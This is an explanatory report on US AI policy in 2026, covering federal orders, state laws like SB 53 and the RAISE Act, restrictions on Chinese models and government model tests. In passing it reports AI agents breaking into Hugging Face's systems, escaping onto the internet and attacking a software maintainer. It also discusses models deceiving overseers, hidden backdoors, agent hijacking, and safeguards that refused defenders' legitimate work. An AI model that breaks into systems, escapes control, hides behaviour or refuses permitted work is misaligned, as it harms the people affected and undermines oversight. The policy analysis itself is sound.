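On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), it covers the cybersecurity of federal systems and critical infrastructure, a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with the government before releasing a frontier model, and enforcement of existing laws. The Attorney General is to prioritize certain crimes, including the use of AI agents to get data illegally for a criminal purpose. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't fit that description well, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do it.

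Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a review in which officials develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Other accounts, such as Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, count the 30 days back from public release. Under Taft's account, the public could wait longer because the trusted partners get the model first.

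The order gives instructions to federal agencies but imposes no duties on developers. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The legal website Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it, and the order invokes none.

Hacking ability determines which models qualify for review. This criterion partly covers loss of control, because an agent may have to break into other computers to escape. But a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at deceiving its overseers would not qualify. The review also comes too late for a case like OpenAI's, which mainly involved an unreleased model.

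### A secret framework

The order required agencies to write a framework setting out the details. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

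The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry officials. These risks don't explain why the review procedure is also secret. The public can't tell how long a review takes, who decides, or whether a developer can appeal.

It has also become doubtful that review is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June.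 A developer that declines a review breaks no law but knows the government has other ways to stop a release.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system opaque and "almost vibes-based" in comments quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying officials had been dismissive of the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed to assess models.

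### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord is not specifically about machines that surpass humans, despite its name.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

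- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three.

The first of these layers comes close to the idea of "loss of control", although the Accord does not use that term in describing them. It says companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Mascellino connects this language with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. This language is the clearest sign that the summer's break-ins changed federal policy.

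The second layer addresses what went wrong at OpenAI better than the first does. OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, but staff let the test continue. An internal team with the power to demand a response might have stopped it, but only if executives listened. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

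Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an auditor could face a deception case under consumer-protection law, but the case would not address whether its model was safe.

The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline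 for auditing by signing a contract.

The White House's December statement also changes the wording slightly, describing controls to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A developer can expect an action without intending it. After the summer's escapes, for example, a developer might expect an agent to look for a way onto the internet.

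### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model will get around oversight. This duty bears most directly on the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

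A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Large developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The reports and summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public may learn little from them.

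SB 53 does not set a safety standard, so a company can comply by writing a weak plan for keeping control of its models and following it. The law also does not require a way to switch a model off. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The legislature passed an earlier version in June 2025. Under that version, reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments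 that used California's law as the base.

Under that earlier wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. This is much less certain under California's list because of its conditions about injury and deception. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, so if the incident did count, the company would have had until 4 August to report it under California's rule and until 23 July under New York's.

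### The threshold of 10^26 operations

SB 53 applies only to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or simple calculations. That is 1 followed by 26 zeros. Engineers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and the active weights are those the network uses for each token. During training, each active weight takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust that weight. Training a model with 150 billion active weights on 80 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, just under three-quarters of the threshold.

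On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed recent progress more to better methods than to extra computing.

Whether the law covers such models depends on what counts toward the total, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The table gives the example of an imaginary company that starts with the model above.

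| Model | New operations | Earlier operations that count | Total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release, after 2.0 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 9.2 × 10^25 | None | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Small update to the first release | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Much stronger model, built from scratch with better methods | 9.5 × 10^25 | None | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
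| Smaller model distilled from the update | 3.0 × 10^25 | Apparently none | 3.0 × 10^25 | Apparently not |

Under the law, the small update is a frontier model but the much stronger one isn't. Distillation is less clear, because the law does not mention it and a regulator might argue that the computing used to generate the training examples should count.

The rules could bring some of Anthropic's models within the definition if its figures cover only the last stage of training, but not if the figures already include every stage. Anthropic would be a frontier developer either way, because the law covers any company that has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" implies that Anthropic has trained at least one. But the duties to report on new releases and incidents apply only to models above the threshold. If Mythos 5 was below it, for example, its attack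 on a software maintainer during the British tests would not have been a critical safety incident in California even if someone had been injured.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, since developers rarely publish how much computing they used, and Kaplan says that public estimates have usually been too high. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. A lower threshold would cover more models but would become outdated in the same way. The June order avoids this problem by testing what a model can do, but outsiders can't see the test. A count of operations has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins.

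The threshold is the same for American and foreign developers. A Chinese developer that crossed it and served Californians would have to file the same reports as an American one, although the state would find it harder to collect a fine from the Chinese company.

### Congress and the states

The administration wants one national standard. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. In June a bipartisan group released a draft bill that would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Neither proposal is law, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

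Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Pillsbury reports that the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, which concerns discrimination by algorithms rather than loss of control.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would go much further than the White House. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill has not become law, and the senators will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Its threshold also has the same problem as California's, so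 several of 2026's leading models might never have entered the programme.

| Text | Does it bind developers? | Is it public? | How does it treat loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | Yes, but its tests are classified | Selects models by hacking ability |
| August framework | Not formally | No | Unknown |
| White House Accord | No | Yes | Covers unintended hacking without using the term |
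| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, but incident reports are confidential | Lists it as an incident if it causes death or injury |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | Largely follows California |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes | Defines it very broadly |

### What models may say to federal agencies

In July 2025 Trump also signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality (Akin, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers.

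In a December 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles. Contracts for language models must require sellers to comply with them, and agencies must get basic documents from the seller, including an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. Users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. If a seller fails to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model.

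If a company sells the Department of Agriculture a chatbot with a strong political slant, the department can demand changes or cancel. The order doesn't cover what the company offers the public, so the company could give the department a neutral version and sell the slanted one to everybody else. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, prohibit companies from offering the public any service that breaks the content rules. A similar American law would very probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

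China's standard uses question banks and pass marks to check compliance, while the American memo relies mostly on documents and complaints. "Ideological neutrality" is still vague enough to give officials a lot of discretion. A developer that depends on federal contracts might adjust its only model to please those officials rather than pay to maintain two, and then the order would affect people who have nothing to do with the government.

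### The argument over stricter rules

The administration's main argument is that strict rules would slow American companies down. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser recalled Vice President Vance's effort to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity". PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump postponed the June order over fears that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead. The change reportedly followed calls from Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). In September Sacks praised the Accord's signatories for accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only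 "a start".

The competition argument is strongest against rules that delay every release and much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which would add little work for a company that had none. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate and to see how companies use models internally. The events of the summer support this view, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice what their own agents had done.

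The administration's informal interventions weaken its case further. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case decisions, made without clear rules, that create major uncertainty for the industry. Companies can plan for a published 30-day review more easily than for informal calls from the White House.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a more difficult objection to stricter rules. It argues that if a developer can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it, the president can demand concessions, which could extend to what the model says. The institute compares this with China, where the government has a veto over AI products and their answers. The "woke AI" order shows that this White House cares about models' political slant. But a secret framework does nothing to prevent such bargaining, even if companies join it voluntarily. A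 statute could limit reviewers to questions such as whether people can monitor and stop the model, and let a developer challenge any other demand in court.

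## How does the United States restrict Chinese models?

The binding American restrictions on Chinese AI models apply to government bodies and defence contractors. Other American companies may use the models, and many do. The administration and Congress have both considered further restrictions, especially since Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026.

### Government devices

The first bans followed the release of DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025. By March, the Commerce Department and the Navy had barred it from government devices, as had states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, according to The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025). Officials cited national security and privacy, because China's data laws could allow its government to obtain the data DeepSeek collects. Officials had earlier banned TikTok from government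 devices over similar concerns.

These orders cover only official phones and computers, so state employees can still use DeepSeek on their own devices. The privacy argument applies only to DeepSeek's own app and API, so a ban on downloaded model files, like the Department of Energy's, needs a different justification.

### Section 1532

The strongest measure in force is section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer (the Chinese investment firm that owns DeepSeek), or by other companies that High Flyer supports or partly owns.

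Contractors may not use this AI to perform a defence contract, though they can use it in unrelated work. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban for research, national-security testing, military operations and mission-critical functions.

The law also required the Secretary to consider banning models from other companies that pose a risk to national security. These companies could be based in China or another listed adversary, under such a country's influence, or on certain American blacklists. The section does not define a risk to national security or give a reason for singling out DeepSeek.

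The ban covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" to it. An American start-up that retrains a DeepSeek model and sells it under a new name can argue that it developed the result itself and that the ban doesn't apply.

### Section 1651 and derivative models

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, reproduced on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, would add ten companies to the ban: Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It would also require the Secretary to issue the guidance on other companies, rather than just consider issuing it, and would give contractors 90 days to comply.

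The section extends the ban to any derivative model, meaning one whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "derived in whole or in material part" from a banned model. Besides distillation, it lists three ways of making one:

- Fine-tuning: training an existing model further on new examples.
- Quantization: storing each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory.
- Merging: combining the weights of several models.

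The bill also counts "any other adaptation technique." It sets no percentage for a "material part" and no limit on how many generations back a model's ancestry counts.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported its version of the defence bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. The committee's leaders released a negotiated text on 8 December. The wording here is from the committee's June version, and the negotiated text may differ because negotiators can change or drop a provision that only one chamber proposed.

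### A worked example

Suppose section 1651 has become law as the Senate committee wrote it, and a company sells the Air Force an AI assistant that helps mechanics find repair procedures. The company used Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, to develop the assistant. How easily an investigator could prove this depends on how the company used Qwen.

| How the company got its model | Evidence in the model file | Is it a derivative? |
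|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen on repair manuals | Strong, because most weights barely change | Yes |
| Quantized the fine-tuned model to fit on a laptop | Strong, because the rounded weights still match | Yes |
| Merged a Qwen model with several others | Weaker as Qwen's share falls | Depends on "material part" |
| Trained a new model partly on Qwen's answers | None in the weights | Depends on "material part" |
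| Rents another American firm's model through an API | No file to examine | Depends on how that firm made it |

With a fine-tuned model, an investigator can compare its billions of weights with Qwen's. Two models trained separately would not match closely by chance.

Distillation makes this comparison useless because the new model has its own weights. Suppose the company trained its model on 400,000 questions and answers from a data supplier, and the supplier had used Qwen to write 30,000 of the answers (7.5%) without disclosing it, because Qwen was cheap. A lawyer for the company could call this immaterial, but a lawyer for the government could reply that those answers taught the model to work through a repair step by step, which is the skill the Air Force is paying for.

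The investigator may not discover that Qwen was involved. If the assistant sometimes introduces itself as Qwen, that is a clue but not proof, since a model can learn such phrases from text on the public internet. Only the supplier's records would show for certain whether Qwen was involved. Section 1651 has no exception for a contractor that didn't know where its training data came from.

The wide reuse of Chinese models makes it harder to trace where a model came from. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A model with an American name may descend from a Chinese one through several intermediate models.

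Section 1652 of the same bill would help by requiring a contractor to give the Defense Department an inventory of the software, data and hardware behind any AI it sells, and to update it within 48 hours of a request. But the inventory's accuracy would depend on what suppliers tell the contractor.

The definition may also cover American models. Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed that some of Inkling's training used a Moonshot model. If that was a material part of the training, defence contractors would need a waiver to use Inkling or anything substantially derived from it.

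### Other bills in Congress

The *No Adversarial AI Act* (H.R. 4142) would extend restrictions to the whole federal government. Representative John Moolenaar introduced it on 25 June 2025 to protect the government from "foreign adversary AI" (Congress.wiki, *No Adversarial AI Act*, 2025). A federal council would list AI made by foreign adversaries, and agencies could not buy or operate the listed systems. PYMNTS identifies the adversaries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

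The council would update the list at least every 180 days. According to Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, an owner could get a model removed by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, subject to the council's review. The owner, who knows more about the model's training than an agency does, would bear much of the burden of proving its origin. An owner who had bought training data could still have trouble proving where the model came from.

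Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* (2025) lists the bill as under deliberation. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. The same deadline applies to a later House bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670).

Other proposals target companies rather than the use of their models. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify, and consider sanctioning, Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models. Senator Hawley's much broader bill would prohibit Americans from advancing AI capabilities within China, according to AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). It has not become law.

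| Measure | Who must comply? | Which AI does it cover? | Stated ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and state device bans | Government staff, on official devices | Mainly DeepSeek | Privacy and national security | Issued from early 2025 |
| Section 1532 | Defense Department and its contractors | DeepSeek and High Flyer, with others possible | National security | Law since December 2025 |
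| Section 1651 | Defense Department and its contractors | Ten more companies, and derivative models | National security | Senate committee's June 2026 text |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | AI from foreign adversaries | Protecting the government from adversaries' AI | Not law |
| Huizenga bill | Would sanction firms that copy US models | Bans no model | Improper copying | Proposed in April 2026 |

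### Accusations against Chinese developers

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of breaking the rules to build Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models, as Uren reports. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

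The timing limits how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Anthropic announced the model's launch on 9 June, and, according to Lawfare's October account of federal licensing, the government forced it offline from 12 June to 1 July. Moonshot would therefore have had less than three weeks of normal access before Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July. That might be enough to improve a nearly finished model, but it can't account for most of Kimi K3's training.

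On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee adds that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

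Five of these six companies are named in section 1532 or 1651. StepFun is not, but the Secretary of Defense could ban its models through guidance.

An accusation of distillation is mainly a complaint about how a company made its model. It supports sanctions on the developer better than a ban on Americans using the model, because copying from Fable does not by itself make a model more dangerous to its users. The accusation also makes it less clear what counts as a Chinese model. If distillation makes one model a derivative of another, as in section 1651, Kimi K3 may be partly derived from an American one.

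### Options the administration dropped and revived

The administration had considered much broader restrictions in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four options. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of them. Some of those officials have since left, and Kimi K3 has strengthened the position of those who favour restrictions.

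The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, which controls what Americans supply to a foreign organisation. The list doesn't control what Americans download from that organisation, so Axios' source seems to have overstated the effect in believing that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the developers' models without a licence. Zhipu's models have spread in the United States while the company has stayed on the list. A listing could still deter customers, and Uren judged in July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies.

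The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The advisory that three agencies published in September 2026 is mostly about copying, so it warns users less about risks in the models themselves.

A third option was an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. This might have come close to a ban, because a cloud provider can't guarantee that a model with trillions of weights contains no hidden behaviour, even if the provider's own servers are secure.

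The Commerce Department also drafted rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models. Unlike the defence acts, these rules could have affected private companies with no government contracts.

A source told Axios that the United States is restricting Chinese models through procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure, an approach the source called "slower and more durable" than a ban. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, has described how such pressure might work: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that Ball also warned against scaring off the largest cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on a major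 American cloud service is probably safer than one that gets it from an unknown reseller.

Informal pressure is hard to challenge in court because there may be no formal decision to challenge. It also affects some companies more than others. A bank's lawyers may reject a Chinese model after a single warning from the federal government, while a three-person start-up may never hear of the warning.

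### The case for restrictions

The House committees set out their case on 20 November 2026. Their investigation began in April and included documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Their main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

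The committees think AI would be harder to remove than telecom equipment. Engineers can find a radio on a mobile-phone mast and take it down, but a model may be inside another company's product under another name, and replacing it can take months. This is a good reason to keep records of which models are in use, and "Know What Is Running" is one of the committees' five headings for recommendations. It is a weaker reason for a ban, because a business that knows which models it uses can plan to replace them.

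Supporters also worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a developer could train into a model. A coding model might write secure software for most customers but leave a flaw when a project mentions a particular weapons system. The committees warn that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. (CAISI's tests have compared Chinese and American models on some of these points.)

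The best argument for judging a model by its origin is that if testers can't reliably find a backdoor, a buyer has to consider who could have put one there and why. The argument is strongest for defence work, where an enemy would gain most from a hidden flaw and the department can afford an alternative. It is much weaker for a chatbot that books restaurant tables. A backdoor might also survive fine-tuning by an American company, which gives section 1651 some justification for covering derivatives.

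Two further concerns are that the models have weak safeguards and that their weights cannot be recalled once published. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, allowing anyone to copy, modify and distribute them. Both concerns are real, but an American ban would do little about them. Procurement rules will not deter a criminal who wants an unrestricted hacking tool, and copies outside the United States would remain available.

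### The case against

Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026) describes two open letters from July 2026 that opposed a broad ban. The Little Tech Association, which represents small technology companies, sent one to the White House science office on 22 July with 179 signatories. The signatories argued that safeguards should depend on what a model can do, who uses it and where. They accepted that open weights are part of China's competitive strategy but concluded that the United States needs its own open models and continued access to Chinese ones.

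Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and others published the second letter two days later. Initially, 25 organisations signed it, and 133 had signed by 28 July. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic had not signed by early August. The signatories argued that open weights make it cheaper to enter the AI business, increase competition and give customers control of their data. They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against illicit copying rather than broad limits on distillation. Huxiu's article suggests they might accept some limits on Chinese models as long as the government did not set a precedent for banning open weights in general.

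Nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had products running directly on Chinese open-weight models, according to Huxiu. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models made up more than 30% of American companies' token use every week from early February, with a peak of 46%. These figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all American AI use, because OpenRouter's customers can easily shop around on price. One company reported saving millions of dollars within months by switching from Claude to DeepSeek.

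The House committees accept part of this argument. They found no American open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones on both cost and quality, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". If the government banned Chinese models before such an alternative existed, small companies would have to pay more or do without.

Opponents also point to cyber defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff first turned to American commercial models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one, so Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. The case shows that defenders need a model that will handle malicious code, but it doesn't have to be Chinese. American developers could offer verified defenders a less restricted version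 or publish a comparable open model.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, sees the push for a ban as regulatory capture. He accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that these companies or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The Decoder adds that cheap Chinese models could hurt the American AI companies that have driven much of the stock market's rise.

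Most of the letters' signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, Hugging Face hosts the model files, and the start-ups want to keep their costs down. These interests don't make either side wrong about security, but they are a reason to trust test results more than either side's predictions.

Opponents have a strong case against a ban on all private use, because the harm would be immediate and the security benefit small. Their case against section 1532 is much weaker, since few start-ups depend on using DeepSeek for defence work. Their case against section 1651 falls between the two. Its list of companies is easy to follow, but its definition of a derivative could make contractors avoid any model whose full history they can't document, including some American ones.

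### Does any measure mention loss of control?

Sections 1532 and 1651 do not mention loss of control, and the No Adversarial AI Act would list models according to who made them. All three could apply to a Chinese model that always obeyed its user, but none would apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers.

Other sections of the Senate's defence bill address AI that acts against orders. Section 1642 would require binding security standards for the Defense Department's AI agents by December 2027. The standards would cover continuous monitoring and procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from "unauthorized action by an agent". Section 1647 would require that people be able to shut down autonomous weapons and targeting systems that behave in unintended ways. Both sections apply to American and foreign AI.

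Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a co-sponsor of the No Adversarial AI Act, also treated the two dangers separately. On the day the bill was introduced, he told a hearing that artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches humans at every mental task) should not be released until it is known to be safe, "whether it's American AI or Chinese AI". The Washington Times (2025) reports that he was drafting a different bill, the AGI Safety Act, to deal with this.

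The supporters' argument that nobody can recall published weights comes closest to a concern about loss of control. But it applies equally to American open-weight models, which none of these measures restricts unless they derive from a banned model. As with China's rules, a ban on domestic use would not stop an agent running abroad, on Kimi K3 for example, from attacking an American contractor.

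## What have government tests of Chinese models found?

Government testers have found that Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months and are generally easier to misuse. Some also repeat the Chinese government's political line, especially in Chinese. None of the tests described here measured whether a Chinese model tends to evade human control.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, has done most of this work. The administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate frontier models from China and to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its evaluations cover up to four things:

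- Capability: how well a model performs tasks such as programming, mathematics or hacking.
- Agent hijacking: how often hidden instructions turn an agent against its user.
- Safeguards: how often a model refuses harmful requests.
- Narratives: how far a model's answers agree with the Chinese government's.

| Models | Published | Capability | Agent hijacking | Safeguards | Narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
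| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | English and Chinese |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking only | No | Only for hacking tasks | No |

In 2026 CAISI shifted its attention from politics to hacking, probably because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model able to independently build sophisticated exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. Officials then had good reason to ask how soon anyone could download a model with the same ability.

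### Eight months behind

To measure capability, CAISI gives models benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and combines the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates an ability score for every model and a difficulty score for every task, so that on CAISI's scale

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

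In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. On a task with a difficulty of 800, V4 Pro would therefore succeed half the time, Opus 4.6 about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI expresses the gap in months by finding an older American model with similar ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results made it look comparable to American models that were two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. On public problems from a mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Scores on private tests are harder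 to inflate because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. V4 Pro may also be worse at long programming tasks.

The gap was smaller in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly finds that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, from February.

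The 2025 tests covered models that their developers have since replaced. At that time, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, and CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model in 2025 for similar performance, but DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

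### Kimi K3's simulated attack

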